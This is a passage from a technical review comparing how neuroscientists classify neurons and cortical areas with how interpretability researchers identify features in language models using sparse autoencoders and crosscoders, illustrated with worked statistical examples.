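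Wide gaps can arise by chance. If 20 cells fall at random on the line from 0 to 1, the largest empty stretch is 0.17 long on average, compared with 0.05 if they were evenly spaced. Analysts can also create a gap by discarding cells whose type is uncertain, since many of those lie in the middle. With 1,000 genes and only 100 cells, some weighted combination of genes will almost always separate any two halves of the cells perfectly, even halves chosen at random. For a fair test, analysts have to choose the combination using some of the cells and look for the gap in others.

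Measurement error can also make two real types look like a continuum, because it widens each group. Two equal bell-shaped groups merge into a single hump when their centres are two standard deviations apart or less.

*Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* reports a test of how distinct cell clusters are in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers had sorted 3,663 inhibitory neurons into 49 clusters. For pairs of clusters, they calculated how much better each cell's gene expression fitted one cluster than the other, using a model fitted to other cells. The scores for basket cells and axo-axonic cells (also called chandelier cells) formed two separate peaks. Their d′, the distance between the groups' averages relative to their spread, was 7.2. The scores for ivy cells and neurogliaform cells, which anatomists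 also treat as distinct types, formed one peak with a d′ of 1.5. A third pair had a d′ of 3.1 and only a slight dip between the two groups.

The middle value is hard to interpret without the histogram, because the two halves of the even line have a d′ of about 3.5 along the line even though there is no dip between them. The researchers concluded that some clusters are discrete, many others divide up a continuum, and some fall in between. As in the motor cortex, the number of clusters grew with the number of cells. It also grew with the number of sequencing reads.

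Other tests measure how abruptly gene expression changes. *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types* ordered the cells of two clusters along their main path of change and fitted an S-shaped curve to the expression of each gene that differed between them. The steeper the curve, the more abruptly the gene switches on. *Quantifying the clusterness and trajectoriness of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Lim and Qiu, 2024) proposed scores for a whole dataset, including one based on the distances between all pairs of cells. Well-separated clusters produce many short distances and many long ones, with few in between.

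### Neurons that shade into one another

Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, recorded the electrical behaviour of more than 1,300 neurons and sequenced the mRNA of the same cells. The broad families of neurons mostly differed clearly in electrical behaviour and shape, but neighbouring clusters within a family usually blended into each other. Across 200 pairs of clusters from the same family, pairs that differed more in gene expression also tended to differ more in electrical behaviour (correlation 0.60). The clustering hadn't used the electrical recordings, so the recordings are independent evidence that the gradual variation is real, although Scala and colleagues acknowledge that technical problems may have added some of it.

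They suggest that the tree of cell types may look more like a banana tree, with a few large leaves, than an olive tree, with many small ones. Continuous variation within families could also explain why the earlier motor cortex study, which supplied the clusters, didn't produce a single number of types. Two exceptions were chandelier cells, which stood apart even at the finest level, and one cluster that lay between two families in both gene expression and electrical behaviour.

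Earlier work sorted the excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse visual cortex into types A, B and C, which lie in the upper, middle and lower parts of these layers. In *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs*, Xie, Jain and colleagues (2024) plotted these cells along the two main axes of variation in their type-specific genes. The cells formed a V shape that fits inside a triangle whose corners correspond to A, B and C. Each corner is an archetype, an extreme pattern of gene expression, and a cell between two corners mixes their patterns. Rearing mice in the dark shifts cells within the triangle without noticeably moving its corners.

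To check that this wasn't three discrete types blurred by noise, Xie and colleagues shuffled each gene's values separately among the cells of each type. Suppose that the value of each of 100 genes equals the cell's position on the even line, and that an analyst has cut the line at 0.5. In a cell at 0.45, all 100 values are 0.45. After shuffling, its values come from cells throughout the left half and average about 0.25. The averages for cells in the left half cluster near 0.25 and those for cells in the right half near 0.75, leaving a gap between them. If the halves had been two discrete types with independent noise in each gene, shuffling would not have changed the distribution, because the genes' values within each type would already have been independent.

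The layer 2/3 cells split into three clusters after shuffling, which supports a real continuum. But the test assumes that noise affects each gene separately, so a technical problem that pushed many genes in the same direction could produce the same result. In the theory that Xie and colleagues use, each archetype specializes in a task and the cells between archetypes share the work, but what these tasks are is still speculation.

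Cells within a type can vary even when the type has clear borders. *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation* describes gradients of gene expression within single types of fly visual neuron and links them to differences in how strongly cells of the same type connect to their partners.

### Borders and gradients in the same brain

Brain-imaging researchers can describe the cortex by gradients instead of areas. *From gradients to cognition* (Nashed, Sandarage and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Researchers take the connectivity profile of each point on the cortex and compute the few axes that best summarize how the profiles differ. The main axis runs from regions for sensation and movement to regions involved in abstract thought, with the default network near the abstract end.

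This method has the opposite weakness to clustering, because it places every point on a continuous scale even if the cortex consists of separate areas. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that the axes can rotate or change with the input data and the algorithm. They also cite evidence that gradients aren't very reliable when researchers scan the same people again, especially in association cortex.

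Gradients and areas can both be useful descriptions of the same tissue. *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior* reports two gradients in the structure of the visual cortex. Ten visual areas fell along the first gradient in exactly the order of the visual hierarchy. Together, the two gradients predicted which area a point belonged to much better than either did alone.

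Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, found both gradual and abrupt changes in the human fetal cortex. They measured gene activity in more than 18 million cells without removing them from the tissue, so they knew where each cell lay. Across most of the cortex, the mix of neuron subtypes changed gradually from front to back, but at the border between the primary visual cortex (V1) and its neighbour V2, the subtypes changed abruptly. This border was sharp at 20 and 21 weeks of pregnancy, but at 18 weeks the mix differed only modestly.

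At 20 weeks the two areas still look the same under a microscope, so an anatomist who relied on cell arrangement would have missed the border between them. The border later becomes clearly visible, although Bailey and von Bonin blurred it in their diagram. Qian and colleagues could not precisely locate the primary areas for touch and hearing in their samples, so the cortex may have other sharp borders at this stage.

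A smooth change in average gene activity doesn't show that individual cells change smoothly. Suppose a gene is fully on in type X and off in type Y, and the share of X falls steadily from 90% at one end of a region to 10% at the other. The average activity then falls steadily too, although every cell is still one type or the other. The average halfway across would be the same if every cell there had the gene half on. Only measurements of single cells can distinguish these cases, so a brain scan can't, because it averages over huge numbers of cells.

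In *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping*, Fan, Scott and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in the thalamus of mice and marmosets (small monkeys). The thalamus lies deep in the brain and exchanges signals with the cortex, and anatomists divide it into nuclei. In its sensory regions, the spatial order of neuron clusters across several nuclei matched their order in gene expression. Then, without using the clusters, Fan and colleagues found the combination of genes that best separated each pair of neighbouring nuclei and examined how its value changed from cell to cell across the border.

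At one border near the front of the thalamus, the values jumped from one peak to another in both species. At four other transitions in the sensory regions, they shifted gradually, and a test found no significant evidence of more than one peak (p-values between 0.29 and 0.68). This doesn't prove that there was only one peak, but these transitions also differed from simulated mixtures of two discrete types. Neurons in the sensory regions that had the same cortical targets also often lay on both sides of a border. The thalamus therefore has some nuclei that are discrete in the traditional sense and others whose borders cross a gradient.

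### Features that need more than one number

The SAEs described so far represent each feature as one direction, present at some strength, but some properties don't fit that description. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same arrangement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If Monday is at 0 degrees and the other days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday are each 51 degrees from Monday, on opposite sides, and both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62. That coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them, but the horizontal and vertical coordinates together identify every day.

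Researchers call such a curve or surface within the space of activations a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues also found curves for temperatures, ages and years, and a bowl-like surface for colours. They fed the model sentences that varied mainly in one of these properties, which makes an orderly curve likely. Their stronger evidence is that when they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related answers changed smoothly. This shows that the activation's position affects the output, but not that days form a continuum, because small changes in an activation usually have small effects. The days may well be seven separate values in a circular order.

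An SAE can represent a circle in two main ways. The first uses a small, fixed group of latents that covers the whole plane. Since activations can't be negative, four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are enough, and any point needs at most two of them. A plane has no preferred axes, so rotating all four by the same angle works equally well. The second way is to tile the circle, with each latent responding to its own stretch. As on the line, adding latents then improves accuracy. If the latents are evenly spaced and only one is active at a time, 4 latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, 8 leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%.

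Two runs can divide the same circle of days differently. Suppose an SAE has only three latents for the seven days, with one active at a time. The best division has groups of two, two and three days, and if the days are equally common, there are seven equally good divisions of this kind. One run might learn a latent for Friday to Sunday, and another a latent for Saturday to Monday. The first latent points towards Saturday and the second towards Sunday, so their cosine similarity is 0.62. The other latents are also shifted by one day, and none of the three has a match in the other run above the usual threshold of 0.7. Someone who compared the runs might conclude that the network has no consistent representation of days. With seven latents, each run could learn one per day, and the disagreement would disappear.

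Bhalla and colleagues argue that this kind of freedom can explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, but they did not compare seeds. A single circle can't explain much of the disagreement in a large dictionary. If four or more latents are evenly spaced in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of 0.71, so the usual test would count rotated latents as shared. Manifolds that span more dimensions leave more freedom. In ten dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of only 0.32 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes, even ignoring signs. The shared spaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents fit this explanation, but those spaces have hundreds of dimensions, so they would have to combine many manifolds or have some other origin.

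Bhalla and colleagues found that none of five SAE designs captured manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B compactly or tiled them neatly. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The latents of one manifold often had dissimilar directions, so comparing directions failed to group them. Grouping latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another worked better. However, the main comparison covered only three latents for each of three known manifolds.

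Tiling could also use up an SAE's latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. A large SAE might therefore divide common manifolds more and more finely and never learn rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features because most of the other latents went to a single manifold. But when the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real networks.

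### Coordinates instead of labels

Because sharp borders and gradual change occur side by side, researchers have to test each border separately. Where they find a continuum, coordinates describe it better than labels. Suppose two laboratories place the same cells on the even line, each with a typical error of 0.02, and divide the line at the same points. They will label about 2% of the cells differently if they use two groups and about 20% if they use ten, although their measured positions differ by only about 0.02 on average in both cases. This may partly explain why fine clusters matched so poorly between the two mouse atlases.

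The hippocampus study clustered the cells and also gave each one a useful coordinate, a single number that best predicted the activity of many genes. This number was highest in cells whose axons end on or near the bodies of other neurons, lower in those that target the branches, and lowest in those that target other inhibitory neurons. Neither a cell's cluster nor its number was enough to predict the other, so a good description of these cells needs both.

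A feature like the days of the week is most naturally described as a plane and an angle within it. Two SAEs could then agree on the plane even if they divide the circle differently. Tools that look for such shapes directly warrant the same scepticism as clustering. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges that the manifolds in its opening illustration took about an hour to select. It also shows four unselected latents, one of which combined two unrelated groups of words, with "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "feel" on the other.

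## Whether different measurements, tasks and individuals give the same units

The disagreements so far mostly arose within one kind of data, when researchers changed a random seed, a resolution setting or an algorithm. Units also often fail to match when researchers measure a different property of the same cells, scan people during a different task, or study different people. One of the measurements may be too poor to show a division that exists, or the cells or brains may really divide in more than one way.

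Suppose gene expression sorts 100 neurons into two equal groups, A and B, and electrical behaviour sorts them into two equal groups, I and II. Half of the A cells are in group I and half in group II, so knowing a cell's gene expression group doesn't help predict its electrical group. Noisy data could produce this result, but not if repeating both measurements puts 95 of the 100 cells back in the same groups. In that case, the cells divide in two independent ways.

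When the measurements agree partly, an old formula from statistics estimates how much of the shortfall is noise:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the correlations between two repeats of each measurement. If both are 0.8, two perfectly correlated properties will have an observed correlation of only 0.8, and an observed correlation of 0.4 implies a true one of 0.5. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

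### Genes, shape and electrical behaviour in one cell

Patch-seq measures gene activity and electrical behaviour in the same neuron, so researchers can compare the two cell by cell. The experimenter seals a fine glass tube onto a neuron in a slice of living brain, injects pulses of current and records the response. A dye fills the cell so that someone can trace its branches later, and the experimenter then extracts the cell's mRNA for sequencing. The method is slow. In a study of mouse motor cortex, Scala and colleagues used it to record from more than 2,000 neurons but could reconstruct the shapes of only 646.

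They assigned each neuron to the existing transcriptomic cluster whose average gene expression correlated best with the neuron's own. This kind of study can test whether clusters predict electrical behaviour, but it starts from predefined clusters.

In *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) used the method on more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons from mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517. Most transcriptomic clusters occupied particular layers of the cortex. According to the Allen Institute, which hosts the data, the study grouped the neurons with all three kinds of data into 28 "met-types", within which shape, electrical behaviour and gene expression are consistent. Each type has only about 18 cells on average, so the list could easily lack rare types.

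The list is also about half as long as the one based on genes alone. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* (Mao and Staiger, 2024) puts the number of transcriptomic types among cortical inhibitory neurons at around 60. Some of these types may differ only in genes that don't affect a cell's shape or firing, and others may differ in ways that 18 cells are too few to reveal.

Among excitatory neurons, Mao and Staiger describe a transcriptomic cluster in layer 4 whose cells belong to several types defined by shape and electrical behaviour. They also describe types defined this way that contain several transcriptomic clusters. Shape and electrical behaviour together matched the clusters better than either did alone. We would expect this if each imperfectly reflected the same division, but two separate properties that both depend on genes could produce the same result.

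Mismatches between neurons' connections and their transcriptomic clusters are harder to attribute to noise. In layer 5, neurons that send their axons to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, fall into different clusters from similar neurons that don't. But neurons in the primary visual cortex that project to two different neighbouring areas form a single cluster. Neurons in the same cluster can also have different targets depending on their brain region. An axon's target is a lasting property of a cell and could plausibly define its type, but adult gene expression doesn't always reflect it. This may be because some of the genes that guided the axon were active only during development.

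### Matching clusters to marks on DNA

Researchers can also compare gene expression with the chemistry that regulates it. Methylation adds small chemical groups to DNA and often silences nearby genes. Chromatin, the packaging around DNA, has to open before a cell can use the genes inside. French and colleagues collected three attempts to match other datasets to the 5,322 clusters of the single-cell mouse atlas.

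| Data | Groups in that data | Atlas clusters with a match | One-to-one pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylation | 4,673 | 87.7% | 145 |
| Open chromatin | 1,482 | 19.5% | Not reported |
| Gene expression in neurons that reach the spinal cord | 76 types | 291 clusters (5.5%) | 0 |

The 145 pairs cover less than 3% of the atlas, but one-to-one matching is a strict test. The methylation study defined its groups partly by location, so a cluster spanning two regions would match two groups even if both datasets were perfect. The chromatin study had only 1,482 groups, which could cover at most 28% of the atlas if each matched a different cluster, so its 19.5% is better than it looks.

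It is less clear that the clusters that match another kind of data are the better ones. If they were, the studies should tend to match the same clusters. But 934 clusters had matches in both the methylation and chromatin studies, barely more than the 889 expected by chance, and only 32 had matches in all three studies, when chance would give about 49. Matched clusters also did not consistently replicate better between the two mouse atlases. About 38% of all clusters in the single-cell atlas belong to a reciprocal pair, compared with 44% of those matched in the chromatin study, 54% in the spinal neuron study, and 36% in the methylation study. The methylation study matched nearly every cluster, so its 36% implies that about half of the clusters it could not match had replicated in the other atlas.

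Different measurements agree much more on broad groups of neurons than on fine clusters. The Transmitter's essay *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* points out that classifications of neurons by gene expression overlap robustly with those by methylation and chromatin. Problems arise when neurons are divided into thousands of clusters, a level at which gene expression alone had already given unreliable results.

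### A type of cell or a passing state

A cluster can also consist of cells that are temporarily in the same state. The Transmitter's essay distinguishes a cell's type, its permanent identity, from its state, and notes that a neuron's activity can change its gene expression for a long time. According to unpublished research mentioned there, clustering can pick out neurons that are in a seizure state. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't sequence the same neuron again later to see whether it has changed clusters.

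Researchers don't have to give each cell a single label. A method by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues treats a cell's gene expression as a sum of several programs, each a set of genes that rise and fall together. A neuron can then express one program for its type and another for its recent activity, much as one activation in a network can have several active latents. In data from mice that had been in darkness or light, the method found activity programs both within and across clusters.

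Xie and colleagues found two such programs when they compared the visual cortex of normal mice with that of mice raised in the dark. One includes metabolic genes and genes that respond quickly to a neuron's activity. It varies independently of the genes that distinguish the types, which makes it a good example of a state. The other consists of some of the type genes themselves, and it accounts for the shift of layer 2/3 cells within their continuum. Atlases of the dark-reared and normal mice would therefore contain different mixes of types, even if both were accurate. Because experience changed some of the genes that researchers use to define types, it is hard to separate type from state cleanly.

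### Borders where several measurements change together

Different measurements can also help researchers decide which borders to draw. *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, 2016) based its map on four kinds of measurement from scans of 210 healthy young adults: the thickness of the cortex, its content of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), its activity during seven tasks, and its functional connectivity at rest. For each measurement, software calculated how steeply the values changed from point to point, which produced a ridge wherever they changed abruptly.

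Two neuroanatomists on the team then looked for places where ridges from at least two independent measurements coincided. They also wanted a similar ridge in the other hemisphere, a statistically reliable difference between the areas on either side of the border, and no sign of a scanning artefact. Nearly all the borders met these criteria. An algorithm then adjusted the exact path of each border. Of the 180 areas in each hemisphere, 83 had appeared in earlier work and 97 were new.

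Area 55b, a small strip in the frontal lobe, shows how the method works. It contains little myelin, and the two eye-movement areas above and below it contain more. It becomes active when people listen to stories, and its connectivity differs from that of both neighbours. These other measurements show an edge in the same place as the myelin map, so it is hard to dismiss the strip as a thin patch, as an anatomist could with the myelin map alone.

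Glasser and colleagues checked the borders in another 210 people. At 96% of the borders, at least two kinds of measurement differed from one side to the other by more than one standard deviation. This is strong evidence that the borders are not accidents of the first sample. But the measurements are not fully independent. Connectivity and task activity both come from the same blood-oxygen signal, and the researchers had used myelin and connectivity maps to help align the 210 brains before looking for borders in those maps. Requiring two measurements to agree also excludes any real border that only one of them can detect.

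### Two maps with 180 areas each

The map by Nieuwenhuys and Broere, which draws on the Vogt school's studies of stained nerve fibres, also has 180 areas per hemisphere. In *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser (2024) looked for areas that the two maps share. They found 61 loci of agreement, but only 33 of these matched one area with one area, or 18% of each map, so the equal totals mean very little. In the other loci, one area corresponded to several, or a set of areas corresponded to another set.

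Agreement was best where the cortex has conspicuous landmarks. Four strips behind the central groove, which process touch and body position, matched one to one. In Brodmann's area 19, the fibre map has 17 areas and the other map has 13, but only one pair matched. The researchers found two sites in the temporal lobe. One was the early auditory cortex, where the fibre map has 14 areas and the other map has 5. The second was MT and its neighbour, MST. Both are rich in myelin, so the fibre stain could reveal an area that Bailey and von Bonin had missed.

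The researchers matched the maps by eye because they could not convert the fibre map to lie on the same surface as the other. They compared pictures together, relying mainly on the areas' relative positions. Each had helped to make one of the maps, and they had no null model for estimating how many loci two unrelated maps would share. By then they also distrusted part of the fibre map, where the areas at the back of the frontal lobe were much too wide, and had redrawn it.

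Some of the mismatch probably reflects poor measurement. The old map lacks a large patch of high myelin that the scans show near the groove between the parietal and occipital lobes. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser suggest that the Vogts' students, who each studied one lobe, may have neglected the boundary between the lobes. The old studies also relied on few brains, whose areas may have been in unusual places. Some of the remaining disagreements could reflect real divisions that are visible in the fibres but not in the scans.

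### Measuring how far two areas overlap

When two maps do lie on the same surface, researchers can measure their overlap. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

$$D(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the sizes of the two areas and $|A\cap B|$ is the size of their overlap. Identical areas score 1, and areas that don't overlap score 0. The same error lowers the score more for small areas. If we move a square with 20-millimetre sides by 2 millimetres, parallel to one side, its old and new positions score 0.90. The same shift gives 0.60 for a square with 5-millimetre sides.

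In 2009, neuroscientists used eight common methods to label a single brain scan, which removed individual differences. The "Superior Temporal" region in the ICBM atlas contains 71% of the "Superior Temporal Gyrus" in the AAL atlas, but only 33% of the ICBM region lies inside the AAL one. Their Dice score is therefore about 0.45. Slightly more of the ICBM region, 36%, lies in AAL's "Middle Temporal Gyrus", so matching the two atlases by name would mislabel most of it.

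On average, a region in one atlas overlapped almost five regions in another. To find out how much similarity chance would produce, the team randomly divided the same brain into as many connected regions as each atlas has. By a standard similarity index, only 3 of the 21 pairs of whole-brain atlases were more alike than these random maps. But that index gives a lower score when one atlas subdivides another's regions. By an index that allows subdivision, most pairs were more alike than the random maps. The main exceptions involved labels from the older Talairach atlas, which fitted the scan poorly. Differences in resolution and alignment thus explained much of the disagreement, though no pair came close to a perfect score.

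### Parcels that move with the task

Salehi and colleagues (2020), in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*, found that the boundaries of functional parcels change with what a person is doing in the scanner. Constable, who also worked on that study, reports in *Structure–function relationships across scales* (2026) that a parcellation can be used to predict which task the person was performing, which would not be possible if the changes were random noise.

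Constable also discusses the objection that a small change in one place might make the algorithm redraw borders everywhere, so that the map changes much more than the brain did. This can happen even with the four values from the earlier k-means example, whose best three groups were {0}, {4, 6} and {10}. If the last value changes from 10 to 7, the best three groups are {0}, {4} and {6, 7}. The points at 4 and 6 are now in different groups, although neither has moved. The new grouping would be a reliable sign of the change from 10 to 7, so being able to predict the task doesn't answer the objection.

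Constable replies that connectivity also changes inside the parcels of a fixed atlas, where no algorithm redraws the boundaries, and that these changes predict the task too. This shows that the tens of millions of neurons in a parcel do not always act as one unit, but not that the cortical areas themselves have moved. The same neurons could keep their lasting connections while working with different partners, just as a cell can keep its type while its state changes.

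How much the task matters may depend on the region and the method. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* compared parcellations of the upper temporal lobe made at rest and during listening tasks. A person's task map overlapped more with their own resting map than with other people's task maps. Two resting maps from the same person usually overlapped even more. So the task had some effect in this region, but differences between people had a larger one.

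### Areas in different people

To find the 180 areas in new people, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize each area's combination of measurements. It detected 96.6% of the areas in 210 people not used to train it. The classifier could recognize an area even in an unusual position, which helped with area 55b because its arrangement varies between people. In the original group, 89% of people had the usual arrangement in the left hemisphere, but in 9 people the area was further up, and in 12 the two eye-movement areas met and split it in two.

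The figure of 96.6% doesn't mean that the borders were in the same places. When the researchers combined each group's individual maps into a single map, the two group maps had a Dice score of 0.96. But when they scanned 27 people twice and mapped each scan separately, the typical score between a person's two maps was only 0.72. Since both maps were of the same person, most of the difference between them must be measurement error. The classifier was also trained to recognize these 180 areas, so its success cannot show that another division would have done worse.

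A group map can be a poor guide to one person's brain. *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* used responses to moving images to locate visual areas in individuals and compared them with the Glasser atlas. The median overlap was 43% for MT and MST together, and 11% for part of a neighbouring area, FST. Many kinds of measurement provide unusually strong evidence for MT, so the low overlap is no reason to doubt that MT exists. The low overlap reflects some mixture of individual variation, imperfect alignment and differences between the two ways of drawing the border.

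Newborns seem to differ from one another even more. Labonte, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, scanned eight sleeping babies over several days and compared maps from the six with enough data. They drew borders where connectivity changed abruptly, which gave each baby about 460 areas across both hemispheres. To test a map, they measured how uniform the connectivity was inside its areas and compared the result with that of 1,000 randomly rotated copies. Each baby's map fitted a separate half of that baby's data much better than the rotated copies did, but it almost never fitted another baby's data better than chance.

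Noise alone doesn't explain this. The connectivity patterns from two halves of one baby's data had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for two different babies. If we correct for measurement noise, the similarity between babies is about 0.62/0.78, or 0.79. That leaves room for real individual differences, but the babies' overall patterns were still clearly related. Small shifts can make a map with 460 areas fit poorly. An earlier group map fitted the babies better when Labonte and colleagues used only the centres of its areas, so babies may have many of the same areas with borders in different places.

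The contrast with the adults is also partly due to method. Glasser and colleagues aligned brains by features of the areas and used the classifier to find each area wherever it lay, while the newborn study laid one baby's fixed borders over another's brain. The babies may also have been at slightly different stages of development, and the borders in their brains were weaker than those in adults.

### Activations, weights and causal effects

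Researchers can make similar comparisons in neural networks. They can measure activations, weights or causal effects. The text used to train an SAE corresponds to the task in the scanner, and other models correspond to other people. Training an SAE on another layer changes where they measure, but the data are still activations.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025. In a simple form, it writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of components:

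$$W=\sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Component $c$ responds to the part of the activation along $v_c$ and adds a multiple of $u_c$ to the layer's output. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, and it favours solutions in which, for any given text, removing all but a few components barely changes the output.

The resulting units need not match the latents of an SAE, even if both methods work perfectly. Suppose texts about cats produce the activation (3, 0), texts about dogs produce (0, 3), and texts about both produce (3, 3). An SAE with two latents will learn one for cats and one for dogs, because no other pair can rebuild all three activations without negative numbers. Now suppose the next layer has the weights (1, 1), so it adds the two numbers. A single component is enough to describe this calculation, even though the activations contain two units. Separate cat and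 dog components would also reproduce the weights, but texts about both animals would then need two components instead of one.

The early versions recovered the known parts of small artificial networks. This is evidence that they can work, but it doesn't show how often weight components would match SAE latents in a large language model. The first version was also sensitive to its settings. A later version that year was less sensitive, but researchers still have to make choices when they work with weights instead of activations.

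Researchers can also group latents by their effect on the output. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported in 2025 that latents with a clear pattern in the texts that activate them often have no clear effect on what the model writes, and vice versa. Few latents scored highly on both measures. A label based on a latent's top texts may therefore be accurate but a poor guide to its causal role. This resembles the case of the neurons whose genes did not predict their targets.

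### Changing the text or the model

The choice of training text can affect which latents an SAE learns more than the random seed does. In one set of GPT-2 experiments, two SAEs with 12,288 latents each had about 55% of their latents in common when only the seed differed. When the seed stayed the same and the training text changed, the overlap fell to between 6% and 29%. It was lowest between a collection of simple children's stories and a broad sample of web text, and highest between two broad collections. Several latents could be matched to the same partner, so a stricter method would probably have given lower figures throughout.

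These SAEs still rebuilt activations from one another's texts reasonably well. The dictionaries may partly cover the same space with different directions, as SAEs with different seeds do. The text also determines which activations an SAE is trained on and how often each kind appears. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues studied a small chat model in which a known direction controls whether the model refuses a request. SAEs trained on general text needed many latents to approximate this direction, while SAEs trained on chat conversations captured it with fewer. General text contains few requests that a chat model would refuse, so a latent for refusal would do little to reduce an SAE's training error on that text.

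The network is easier to study than the brain in this respect because its weights stay fixed, so a change of text cannot have reorganized it the way a task or a month in the dark might reorganize a brain. Researchers can also run both SAEs on the same new passages and check whether their latents are active at the same points, which would distinguish a difference in the dictionaries from a difference in the texts.

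Comparing models raises an alignment problem similar to the one in comparing people. Two networks trained separately do not share a set of coordinates, so the cosine between a latent in one and a latent in the other is meaningless. Researchers have to match such latents by their activity on the same text. A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights and is trained further, so its directions are often still comparable with the original's. SAEs trained on an original model often, but not always, work well on its chat version.

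A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one set of latents for two models at once. Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and a latent whose direction has almost no length in one of them seems to be exclusive to the other. But the sparsity penalty can create this appearance. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 in a chat model, and the original model represents the same property weakly, at strength $b$. If $x$ is the length of the latent's direction in the original model, that length adds

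$$(b-x)^2+\lambda x$$

to the loss. The minimum is at $x=b-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $b$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a property present at a strength of 0.04 disappears from the original model altogether.

Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that many latents that seemed exclusive to a chat model were artefacts of this kind. When they trained a crosscoder without that penalty, most of the false differences disappeared. Some latents were still specific to the chat model, including several that respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

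## Tests that do not depend on the classification itself

Cell clusters and cortical maps can be as misleading as the crosscoder's false differences when researchers judge them by the data that produced them. A fairer test uses something the classification did not, such as a random map, a separately measured property, or a system whose parts we already know.

Passing such a test can mean that a unit fits the data better than a random unit would, that it helps with a practical task, or that changing it changes what the brain or network does. Some units meet one of these standards but not the others.

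### Clusters tested on the data that made them

Suppose the activity of one gene in 100 cells follows a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so there are no groups. If we split the cells at 0, the two halves average about −0.80 and 0.80, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.60. The usual test for a difference between two groups divides the gap of 1.60 by its standard error, here 0.12, which gives 13. Anything above 2 normally counts as significant. But the test assumes that the groups were formed without using this gene's activity, and here we used nothing else to form them.

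Holding out some cells does not solve the problem by itself. If we find the cutoff in 50 cells and apply it to the other 50, we are still sorting cells by the same gene, so the two resulting groups differ just as much. The motor cortex study avoided this by holding out genes as well as cells.

Anna Neufeld, Daniela Witten and colleagues proposed another solution in 2022, which is to split the counts. Software flips a coin for every mRNA molecule, so a count of 12 might become 7 in one table and 5 in another. The analyst clusters the cells with one table and tests the clusters with the other. For cells of one kind, the covariance between the two halves of a count is

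$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{V-\mu}{4}$$

where $\mu$ is the average count and $V$ its variance. If the counts vary only because of random sampling, $V$ equals $\mu$ and the covariance is zero. Real counts often vary more than that. With an average of 10 and a variance of 30, the halves have a correlation of 0.5, and much of the circularity returns.

Even a clean split of the data rules out only clusters that consist of noise. If clustering divides a continuum in two, the cells in the two halves do differ in gene expression, so they will differ in the second table too.

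Significance tests for clusters compare them with the clusters that would be found in a single population. Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry published one for single-cell data in 2023. It fits a model of one population to the cells, simulates new cells from that model, clusters them and checks whether the real clusters are better separated than the simulated ones. In the bell-curve example, cutting at the average explains 64% of the variance. It would explain about the same share in simulated cells, so the 64% is not evidence for two groups. When Grabski and colleagues applied their test to atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum, they found several cases where cells had been split into too many clusters, and also recovered types that experiments had confirmed.

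The result depends on the null model. Splitting cells that lie evenly along a line into two equal halves explains 75% of their variance, and splitting 1,000 cells drawn from a single bell curve would almost never explain that much. A test that uses a bell curve as its null model would therefore correctly reject the bell curve for the evenly spaced cells, even though they have no groups either.

### Random patches of a smooth cortex

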